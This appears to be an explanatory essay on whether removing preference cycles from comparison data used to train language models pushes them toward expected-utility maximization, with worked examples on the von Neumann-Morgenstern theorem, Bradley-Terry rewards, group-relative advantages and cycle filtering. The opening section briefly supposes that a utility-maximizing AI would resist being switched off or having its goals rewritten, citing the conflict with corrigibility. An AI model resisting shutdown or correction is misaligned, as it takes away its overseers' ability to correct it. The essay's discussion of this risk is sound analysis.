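# Does training on preferences with the contradictions removed push AI models toward utility maximization?

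## Preferences, utility functions and how models are trained on comparisons

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by training it on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. The comparisons often contradict each other. A language model acting as the judge may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a preference cycle, and no ranking from best to worst fits it. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 5 to 9 percent of cases when leading models judged groups of four responses, and proposed deleting the comparisons that cause them before training. More generally, removing or correcting comparisons until no cycle remains is called coherence filtering.

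In the theory of rational choice, an agent whose preferences are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximizing a single quantity, its expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that this is a good reason to think about sufficiently advanced AI in terms of expected utility. If removing contradictions from training data also turned models into maximizers, this routine clean-up step would have safety consequences, because an agent that scores every outcome on one scale will usually expect a lower score if somebody switches it off or rewrites its goals. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, that utility functions can conflict with corrigibility, an AI system's capacity to cooperate when its makers try to correct it.

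### Preferences and the numbers that fit them

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. Response C tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. We can add a response B that suggests only an apology.

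A ≽ B means that a person considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the person strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the person is indifferent, written A ∼ B. Preferences are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C. With three responses and no ties, there are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions. Six match a ranking from best to worst and the other two are cycles, so a judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. With four responses, 40 of the 64 possible patterns contain a cycle, which raises the coin-flipping rate to 62.5 percent. By comparison, judges with a rate of 5 to 9 percent are mostly consistent.

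A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete. Complete means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. No utility function u can represent a cycle of preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

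These numbers contain little information beyond the ranking. If the student ranks A over B over C, the utilities 3, 2, 1 fit, and so do 100, 2, 1. Suppose the student can choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. The flip's average utility is 2 under the first set of numbers, the same as B's, but 50.5 under the second, far higher than B's. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine whether the student would prefer the flip to B.

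### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern closed this gap in the 1940s by asking what an agent prefers among lotteries, that is, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Write pL + (1 − p)N for a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. No pair leaves the agent without a verdict.
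- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, some probability p makes pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Nothing is so good or so bad that no odds could balance it.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero. Mixing both sides with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability: EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

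The theorem's proof constructs the utility function, using the axioms at different steps. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best one and a worst one, which are assigned utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, for every outcome in between there is some probability q at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance q of the best and 1 − q of the worst. That q is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows every prize in a lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the whole lottery to one gamble between best and worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities in the lottery. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers whichever lottery has the higher average.

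The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so the theorem fixes utilities only up to scale and zero point. Suppose the student is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of A and a quarter chance of C. Then B has utility 3/4. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, B would have utility 4, still three quarters of the way up. Any function au + b with a > 0 represents the same preferences as u, so the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful but their absolute levels are not.

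The theorem is about representation, so an agent can satisfy it without computing or storing a utility. Yudkowsky concedes this with the example of a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows. The administrator's spending will fit some consistent price per life, though the administrator may never have thought of one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then gather human comparisons of responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces the human labellers. This is now common practice. Liu and colleagues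 name Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the leading models whose training relies on pairwise comparison.

Comparing responses can work better than grading each one separately, because a judge that sees one response at a time can't weigh it against the others, and its grades drift. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of training for long-form writing, models trained on separately graded responses averaged 38.98 on the overall score, while those trained on comparisons of every pair averaged 46.25. Comparing every pair takes more judgments, since eight responses make 28 pairs.

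The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

A's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives A about 73 wins in 100, and a gap of 2 gives about 88. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a random utility model, in which every response has a fixed score, each act of judging adds random noise to it, and the response with the higher noisy total wins. The formula follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. The gap between two scores therefore measures how reliably the judge picks the higher-scoring response, whereas the gap between two von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measures what risks an agent would run to get one outcome over another.

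The developer fits the reward model to the comparisons by adjusting it to make the total loss small, where the loss on each comparison is −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the data contain only a cycle, with one comparison each of A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit gives all three the same score. The three score gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, so starting from equal scores, lowering the loss on one comparison raises the combined loss on the other two by more.

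Some developers skip the reward model and compute rewards directly from the comparisons. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of safety training for models that use tools, a judge compares every pair in a group of four attempts at a task. An attempt earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so its reward lies between 0 and 3. Counting wins can hide a cycle just as fitting a reward model can, because the attempts in the cycle can end up with equal rewards.

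### From a reward to an updated model

The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible response a probability. Developers rarely train it to maximize reward without constraint. The standard objective adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues show that the ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities total 1. If β = 1 and three responses that began equally likely score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities become about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The best response becomes the most likely, but the policy still sometimes produces the worst.

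In practice the policy gets there by many small updates, and a common recipe for these is group relative policy optimization. *OR Else* (2026) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper and notes its later use at larger scale in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a response to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes dropping the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and using the group as the yardstick. The policy writes G responses to one prompt, and each receives an advantage:

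advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A small example shows where coherence filtering has an effect. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to a fourth response, D. We can score each response by its wins minus its losses, as Liu and colleagues do, first with the cycle in place and then after deleting the comparison of C over A.

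| Response | Score with the cycle | Advantage | Score after deletion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.58 | +2 | 1.07 |
| B | +1 | 0.58 | +1 | 0.53 |
| C | +1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |
| D | −3 | −1.73 | −3 | −1.60 |

With the cycle left in, training pushes A, B and C up by the same amount. After the deletion, it favours A and does not push C up or down. Deleting the judgment that A beats B would instead have put B on top. In this case, the filter adds an order among the top three that was not in the raw judgments, and the policy learns from it. Without D in the group, the unfiltered cycle would have given three equal scores and so no update.

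The advantages do not change if someone doubles every score in a group or adds ten to all of them. Utilities can be rescaled and shifted in the same way, but the similarity is limited because the method does its division separately for every prompt. A group whose scores barely differ gets pushes as strong as a group whose scores are far apart, while for a maximizer of expected utility it would matter a great deal which of two choices had more at stake. Lambert describes the resulting bias toward prompts with little variation in score, and a variant of the method drops the division to avoid it.

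### Four links

Whether training on a filtered set of comparisons produces an agent that maximizes expected utility depends on four separate questions, and answering yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Is the reward coherent? One number per response can never form a cycle, so a fitted reward model ranks responses whatever data went in. What cycles threaten is the match between the reward and the judgments behind it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, barring ties, some reward agrees with every majority judgment if and only if those judgments contain no cycle. The labellers need not be confused for this to fail. If one third of them rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

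2. Does a coherent ranking amount to expected utility? Filtering enforces transitivity, which is one axiom of the four. Judges normally compare finished responses and never lotteries over them, so their verdicts leave continuity and independence untested. Lambert observes that the theorem in principle licenses designers to build reward functions out of preferences, and that its assumptions fit real labellers poorly: their preferences drift, and the way a screen presents the options can change the choice.

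3. Does training pass the coherence on to the model? The reward is a tool of the developer, and the policy is a different object that training has adjusted with it. A policy that writes high-scoring emails to professors might still go in circles when someone asks it to judge three such emails. It might also judge emails consistently and then choose inconsistently between outcomes in the world, such as a cured disease or a sum of money.

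4. Does the coherence govern what the model does? Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions about which outcome it would rather see and fit a utility function to the replies. Whether the same function predicts its conduct, when it has tools, a task and nobody asking about preferences, is something that only a record of its actions can settle.

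## How preference cycles are removed, and whether they are errors

When a judge's verdicts form a cycle, no reward can agree with all of them, so a developer who wants full agreement has to drop some. Graph theorists call a set of comparisons a feedback arc set if removing it leaves no cycles. The usual aim is to find the smallest such set, to keep as many verdicts as possible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, built this step into the training loop and called it Deconflicted Graph Rewards. Their 2026 revision, *Voting with the Graph*, renames it Topological Consensus Rewards. The revision also attributes most cycles to random measurement error, whereas the first version described cycles as logical contradictions.

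### From verdicts to a filtered reward

The procedure has five steps.

1. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie leaves no arrow.
2. A greedy rule, which Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993, puts the responses in order. A response that no remaining response beats goes to the front, and one that beats no remaining response goes to the back. If there is neither, the response with the most wins minus losses among those remaining goes next in front.
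3. The procedure deletes every arrow that points backward, from a response lower in the order to a higher one.
4. Each response's score is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that survive.
5. The scores become advantages by the usual formula of group relative policy optimization.

The greedy rule is a shortcut. Finding the smallest feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large group. The first version of the paper proposed trying every possibility for groups of up to ten responses and using the 1993 rule only for larger groups.

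Take four responses. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A.

| Response | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | Advantage | Wins minus losses, without D over A | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1.00 | +2 | 1.26 |
| B | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | 0.63 |
| C | −1 | −1.00 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.26 |

Every cycle in this group includes D's win over A, and no other single deletion would break them all. The filtered reward ranks A first and D last, although the judge preferred D to A. The raw count of wins had already ranked A above D, so the filter only breaks the ties between A and B and between C and D.

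The unfiltered reward was also one number per response, so it already had no cycles. The filter only changes which ranking the policy learns from. If a coherent reward is enough to push a model toward utility maximization, unfiltered training should push it that way too.

The shortcut can also go wrong in this example, because A and B tie at +1 and the greedy rule has to choose between them. If it places A first, the final order contradicts only D's win over A. If it places B first, the other three still form a cycle, and the final order may be B, A, C, D. That order contradicts two verdicts, A over B and D over A, and puts B on top with a score of 2.

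A bare three-cycle is worse. Its raw scores are all zero, so without a filter the policy learns nothing from the group. Deleting any one verdict changes the scores to 1, 0 and −1, and the choice of verdict determines the winner. The advantage formula rescales every group, so these scores become advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A consistent ranking of the three responses would give scores of 2, 0 and −2 but the same advantages, so training pushes the policy as hard toward an arbitrary winner as toward a clear one. If the tie-break depends only on the order in which the policy wrote the responses, these pushes are in random directions and should mostly cancel out over many prompts.

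Of the 40 cyclic patterns possible among four responses, 24 have the same shape as the worked example and a single best repair. In the other 16, three responses form a cycle, and the fourth either beats all three or loses to all three.

### What the filter gains

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 1,000 queries from real users, with the larger Qwen3-32B as judge. They ran each method five times and measured the trained models' win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, with GPT-4.1 as judge. One of the rival methods was HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. It treats each win as a gap of 1 between two scores and chooses the scores that fit those gaps with the least squared error.

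| Treatment of the verdicts | Arena-Hard win rate (%), with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Raw win rates, no filter | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The filter's lead over raw win rates is 1.3 points. With five runs per method and this much spread, a plain t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the lead could be luck.

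The HodgeRank row also gives a sense of how much luck affects the results. When the judge has compared every pair, a response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. The advantage formula cancels that division, so HodgeRank and raw win rates give the policy the same signal apart from how they handle ties, but their results differ by 0.9 points.

A second experiment, which repeated the comparison with four different prompts for the judge, provides better evidence. Topological Consensus Rewards beat raw win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points under every prompt, which would be unlikely if the filter did nothing. A real gain of about one point seems likely. It can't be very large, because the filter leaves most groups unchanged. Leading judges produced a cycle in only 5 to 9 percent of four-response samples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models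 and judges. The rate in training may be higher, since training responses all come from one model and are closer in quality.

Oddly, the more accurate the judge was under the four prompts, the more cycles it produced. The least accurate prompt had 76.8 percent accuracy and 2.3 percent cycles, while the most accurate had 85.7 percent accuracy and 6.7 percent cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ties, since a prompt that presses the judge to name a winner yields more verdicts, right and wrong, and more verdicts can form more cycles. Two of the prompts test this fairly cleanly, because they list the same criteria and differ mainly in what the judge should do when unsure. The cautious prompt, which told the judge to call a tie whenever it was unsure, was the least accurate of the four, with 2.3 percent cycles. The decisive prompt had 82.0 percent accuracy and 5.7 percent cycles.

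Part of the pattern follows from the definitions. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the human-preferred response, so a tie counts as a mistake. A tie also adds no arrow, so a judge that prefers A to B and B to C but rates A and C as tied has no cycle, even though its verdicts aren't transitive. A judge that answered "tie" to everything would have a cycle rate of zero. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge ranks responses consistently.

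### Why studies report such different cycle rates

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report much more worrying figures in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. They had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each problem and found at least one cycle in 64 percent of cases on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 38 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Their method, PGED, adds up the verdicts of several judges, deletes a feedback arc set with as little total weight as possible, and ranks each response by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of wins. *ELSPR* (2025) applies the same kind of filter earlier, to the data used to train the judge.

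Most of the gap between 5 percent and 64 percent comes from the number of responses. Four responses contain 4 possible triples and ten contain 120, which gives thirty times as many chances for a cycle. If each triple had an independent 0.85 percent chance of being cyclic, ten responses would contain a cycle 64 percent of the time. To get 5 to 9 percent with four responses, the chance per triple would have to be 1.3 to 2.3 percent. This calculation is rough, because triples overlap and one bad verdict can make several of them cyclic, but it suggests that GPT-4o was no less consistent than the judges with lower reported rates. A judge that decided each comparison between ten responses by coin flip would avoid a cycle about once in ten million attempts.

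Counting triples directly avoids this problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of three models at a time over a large set of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, between 4 and 8.5 percent of triples violated transitivity, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent, not far below the 25 percent expected from a judge that chooses at random.

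### The case for treating cycles as noise

Deleting verdicts makes sense if the deleted ones are mostly wrong, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that they are by counting cycles. Suppose the responses have a true order from best to worst, and each verdict matches it with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the others. If the judge wrongly prefers the worst of eight responses to the best, each of the six in between completes a three-way cycle with that verdict when the judge correctly compares it with both the best and the worst, which has probability p². With p = 0.8, the wrong verdict is in 6 × 0.64, or about 3.8, three-way cycles on average.

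A correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if some other verdict is wrong. If each verdict is correct with probability p, each third response adds at most p(1 − p) to the expected number of cycles containing a given correct verdict. With six third responses and p = 0.8, the total is at most 0.96. For responses far apart in the true order, wrong verdicts lie on roughly p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct ones, which is 4 times as many at p = 0.8 and 9 times as many at p = 0.9. A procedure that targets the verdicts that conflict most with the rest should therefore select mainly errors. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85 percent of the verdicts that the greedy rule deleted were wrong, compared with 20 percent of all verdicts. But the simulated judge was designed to satisfy the assumptions, so the simulations don't show whether real judges do.

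Even if the assumptions hold, the argument doesn't help to compare two responses that are next to each other in the true order. No third response lies between them, so right and wrong verdicts about them lie on equally many cycles on average, and the cycles contain no information about which response is better.

Small groups of responses also weaken it. Assume for both examples that all true orders were equally likely beforehand and that each verdict has a 90 percent chance of being right. In the four-response example, there is a 78 percent chance that D's win over A was a mistake, so deleting it was probably right. In the three-response example, each verdict has only a 37 percent chance of being wrong. Whichever one the filter deletes was probably correct, and the response then ranked first has a one-in-three chance of being the true best. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three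 responses are a boundary case and recommend at least eight for strong results.

Tests on problems with checkable answers give some direct support to the view that cycles are noise. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question and choose among them by pairwise comparison. Removing cycles before choosing raised its HumanEval score from 61.0 to 68.9 and its average over five benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.0. If the cycles had reflected real differences in quality, removing them should not have helped the judge find working code. On AlpacaEval, which has open-ended instructions, the same judge gained only 0.1 points, though three smaller judges gained 0.8 to 2.2.

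Hu and colleagues also proved that merging many judges' verdicts and then removing cycles recovers the true order almost surely as the number of judges grows. The proof again assumes that the judges make random errors independently of one another, and that each judge gets fewer than half of its verdicts wrong. If all the judges favour longer answers, they share the same error, and adding more judges won't remove it.

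### The case against

Xu and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the judge and still found cycles. They set its temperature to 0, so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. They also showed it each pair in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results. Much of the remaining inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Position bias is an error, but a systematic one, and the counting argument works only if errors in different comparisons are independent.

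Cycles also appeared on instructions where the order of presentation did not affect GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute these to a rock-paper-scissors pattern in the judge's criteria when the answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles are just careless mistakes.

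A perfectly careful judge can produce a preference cycle. Suppose the judge ranks three responses, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity, and in each pair prefers the response that wins on more criteria. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The cycle comes from counting criteria won. If the judge instead graded each response on each criterion and preferred the one with the higher total, it could never produce a cycle.

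One prompt in the Alibaba experiments lists five criteria with weights from 30 down to 10 percent, and a judge could follow it in either way. It produced the most cycles, at 6.7 percent, but a much shorter prompt produced almost as many, at 6.3 percent. The shorter prompt told the judge to prefer clear winners and named safety, helpfulness, accuracy and clarity without weighting them, so the longer list and its weights probably added few cycles.

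The cycles that Xu and colleagues found did not form a stable pattern either. When they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, no cycle remained among the 20 models they compared, and the win rates differed only slightly from those that a single score per model would predict. Together, the studies suggest that an AI judge's cycles come from random errors, position bias and clashes between criteria, in proportions that depend on the task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that where most cycles reflect real preferences, their filter may delete valid ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rules out sampling noise as the full explanation for cycles in models' own choices between options.

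### Cycles that nobody's mistake explains

The majority preferences of a group of labellers can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. For example, if three equal blocs rank three responses as (A, B, C), (B, C, A), and (C, A, B), majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Deleting the majority preference for C over A leaves the first bloc's ranking, and deleting either of the others leaves another bloc's ranking. In this case, the filter favors one bloc's preferences over the others' without correcting anyone's error.

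Liu, Long and colleagues proved that such cycles are the only obstacle to a reward that agrees with every majority. If there are no cycles and no ties, moving repeatedly from any response to one that a majority prefers never leads back to an earlier response, so the process must end at a response that beats all the others. That response gets the highest reward, and repeating the process with the remaining responses ranks them all. In each pair, the reward only has to be higher for the response the majority prefers. The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter, because the gaps between its scores must also match the sizes of the majorities.

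They also showed that checking triples is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose a longer cycle includes A beating B, B beating C, and C beating D. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-cycle. If A beats C, we can leave B out and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a three-cycle.

They also show that if at least three labellers each rank n responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty exponentially fast as n grows. The chance rises because more responses contain more separate triples, any of which could be cyclic. Three random rankings of three responses produce a cycle with probability 1/18. If 30 responses are divided into ten separate triples, the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56 percent. With 300 responses and a hundred triples, it falls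 to 0.3 percent.

Real labellers don't rank at random, so Liu, Long and colleagues extended the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those remaining in the same way, and so on. The chance of a cycle still tends to one, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds.

That condition limits what the theorem implies for training. It means that no response is ever overwhelmingly better than the rest, however many there are, and that the number of labellers stays fixed as responses are added. A group of eight responses that differ visibly in quality may well have no cycle. And if the panel grows while the responses stay the same, the majority preferences come to follow the order of the responses' weights, wherever these differ, and the cycles disappear. Under the Luce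 model, then, a cycle in a small panel can be due to chance in who was on it. But when three equal blocs produce the cycle, asking more people would only confirm it. Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6 percent of all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses lead to a cycle.

### Training that keeps the cycles

Instead of deleting or ignoring cycles, developers can use HodgeRank's existing measure of how much of a set of verdicts its scores fail to explain. In the four-response example, the scores explain one sixth of the squared variation, compared with five sixths for a clean ranking of four responses. For a bare three-cycle, they explain none of it. Responses that differ only by a cycle get equal scores, as a worked example in *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021) also shows.

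Jiang and colleagues wanted every ranking to come with such a measure of its reliability, because they thought cycles "may very well be an inherent characteristic of the data". In their example, gourmets cannot agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. A ranking of these foods is reliable in placing the second group above the first, but its order within each group is arbitrary. A developer could use the part a ranking leaves unexplained to give prompts whose answers have no clear order less weight in training, instead of inventing a winner.

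Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, go further and drop the reward model. They train a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can predict preference cycles. The policy then plays a game against a rival policy, in which each writes a response and the one that people would prefer wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no rival can beat more than half of the time.

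One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows the difference from reward training. Suppose 32 percent of people prefer B to A, 34 percent prefer A to C, and 34 percent prefer C to B, and each person is indifferent about the other pairs. A fitted reward is slightly higher for A than for B or C, so a policy that maximizes only this reward always writes A. The equilibrium policy writes A and B 34 percent of the time each, and C 32 percent. If the first group grows to 34 percent and the other two shrink to 33 percent each, the reward-maximizing policy switches from always writing A to always writing B. In the equilibrium policy, each response's share changes by only one or two percentage points. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model would reduce this contrast, because the three rewards are almost equal.

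Liu, Long and colleagues worked out when the equilibrium policy mixes responses. If one response beats each of the others by majority, the policy always gives that response, even if the others form a cycle. If there is no such response and there are no ties, the policy must mix at least three responses. Under the bounded Luce model, the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, it falls about as fast as 1/√n.

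Here the training target differs from a ranking. A maximizer of a fixed reward never needs to randomize, since always giving the best response does at least as well as any mixture. So no fixed reward would have the 34-34-32 mixture as its only optimum unless some penalty were added. During training, each response still receives one number, its chance of beating the current opponent, but that number changes as the opponent changes. In one version of the method, the opponent is a blend of the policy's current and starting states. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators.

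A preference model flexible enough to represent any cycle may struggle with the ordinary ranking that makes up most of the data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add a cyclic term to the usual gap between two reward scores and convert the total into a probability that one response beats the other. In the simplest version, each response has a position on a circle and tends to beat the responses on the half-circle ahead of it. Three evenly spaced responses with equal rewards then form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70 percent of the time if the cyclic term has a strength of 1. If A's reward rises by 2, A beats B 95 percent of the time and C beats A only 24 percent. A large enough difference in reward always overrides the cycle, because the cyclic term has a maximum.

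On RewardBench 2, the split model reached 57.6 percent accuracy when built on a small Gemma model, compared with 55.9 percent for Bradley-Terry. On a larger Llama model, the figures were 71.0 and 70.1 percent. These gains don't establish that people's preferences contain real cycles. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell good responses from bad ones, so predicting a cycle correctly doesn't raise the score. Removing single components of the split model changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, nearly as much as the gains. The cyclic part also captured some of the ordinary ranking, so its size can't measure how cyclic the data are.

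Huang and colleagues then used the split model to train policies by self-play, weighting the ranking more heavily at first and gradually increasing the weight on the cyclic part. With the Gemma-based preference model, their policy won 46.8 percent of comparisons on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9 percent for self-play with Bradley-Terry scores. Some of that lead may come from the changing weights, which the Bradley-Terry training did not use. But the result makes it hard to argue that good training requires a judge's preferences to fit a single ranking.

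## What a ranking without cycles leaves open about expected utility

If the filter works and the comparisons left for a prompt contain no cycle, some utility function gives the winner of each comparison a higher value than the loser, even if the judge called some pairs a tie. The argument that Liu, Long and colleagues used for majorities also applies here. Without cycles, there is always a response that nothing beats, so we can put it first, remove it and repeat with the rest. We then number the n responses from n for the first down to 1 for the last. If X beats Y, Y can't be removed before X, so X gets the higher number.

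The option the judge prefers is guaranteed a higher number, but an option can also get a higher number without being preferred. If the judge prefers A to B and calls both tied with C, then C can come first, second or last, and the numbers will rank C against A and B even though the judge did not.

The wins-minus-losses scores that Liu, Zhang and colleagues use can contradict the comparisons left after cycles are removed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, D and E, and every other pair is a tie. There is no cycle, but A scores 1 and B scores 2, so training favours B over A even though A beat B. Such cases should be uncommon, since the judges in their tests picked a winner in about 92 percent of pairs. When every pair has a winner and there are no cycles, the scores always follow the ranking.

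### The missing number

Since the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, a ranking of A over B over C leaves open only one number, how far B lies along the way from C to A. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but on both scales 20 degrees Celsius is a fifth of the way from freezing to boiling. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only the ranking. Frank Ramsey answered in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more.

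*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compare two gaps in utility using only preferences. For options A, B and C, the gap between A and B is α times the gap between B and C exactly when the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and C otherwise. If the gaps are equal, the agent is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C.

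We can apply this test to wins-minus-losses scores. A judge ranks three responses, A over B over C, without cycles. The policy then happens to write a fourth response, D, which the judge places either between A and B or between B and C.

| Ranking of the group | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | A–B gap divided by B–C gap | Chance of A that makes a gamble on A or C worth B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
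| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, D, B, C | 3 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| A, B, D, C | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

An even gamble on A or C has an average score of 0 in all three groups. This is equal to B's score in the first group, higher in the second and lower in the third, even though the judge's opinion of A, B and C never changed. No fixed von Neumann-Morgenstern utility allows this, because changing its zero or unit doesn't change the ratio of the gaps between the utilities of A, B and C. Converting the scores to advantages doesn't fix this, since it only shifts and rescales them.

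In a ranking without cycles, each response scores 2 points less than the one just above it, so the gap between two responses is 2 points plus 2 for every response ranked between them. The gap therefore depends on what else the policy writes. Suppose A, B and C are in a group with five other responses, and 10 percent of the policy's responses fall between A and B in quality and 50 percent between B and C. The expected gap is then 3 points between A and B and 7 between B and C. If training later swaps the two percentages, the expected gaps become 7 and 3.

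### Clean rankings that no expected utility fits

An agent can rank everything without a cycle and still violate independence and continuity, so a ranking without cycles isn't necessarily an incomplete report from an agent that has a utility for every outcome. Bowling and colleagues show such violations with goals that combine a reward to maximize with a limit on something else.

For example, a developer might want the most helpful model that gives harmful answers to at most 1 percent of requests. The developer would rank any model over that limit below every model within it.

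| Model | Average helpfulness | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| W | 7 | 1% |
| X | 5 | 0% |
| Z (refuses everything) | 0 | 0% |
| Y | 9 | 2% |

The developer ranks them W, X, Z, Y, and a filter would delete nothing. Suppose the developer sends a random half of all requests to Z and the other half to either X or Y. X and Z together average 2.5 in helpfulness with no harmful answers. Y and Z together average 4.5 with 1 percent harmful answers, which is within the limit, so the developer prefers the mixture with Y. Yet the developer preferred X to Y on their own, and under independence, mixing each with Z should not change that preference.

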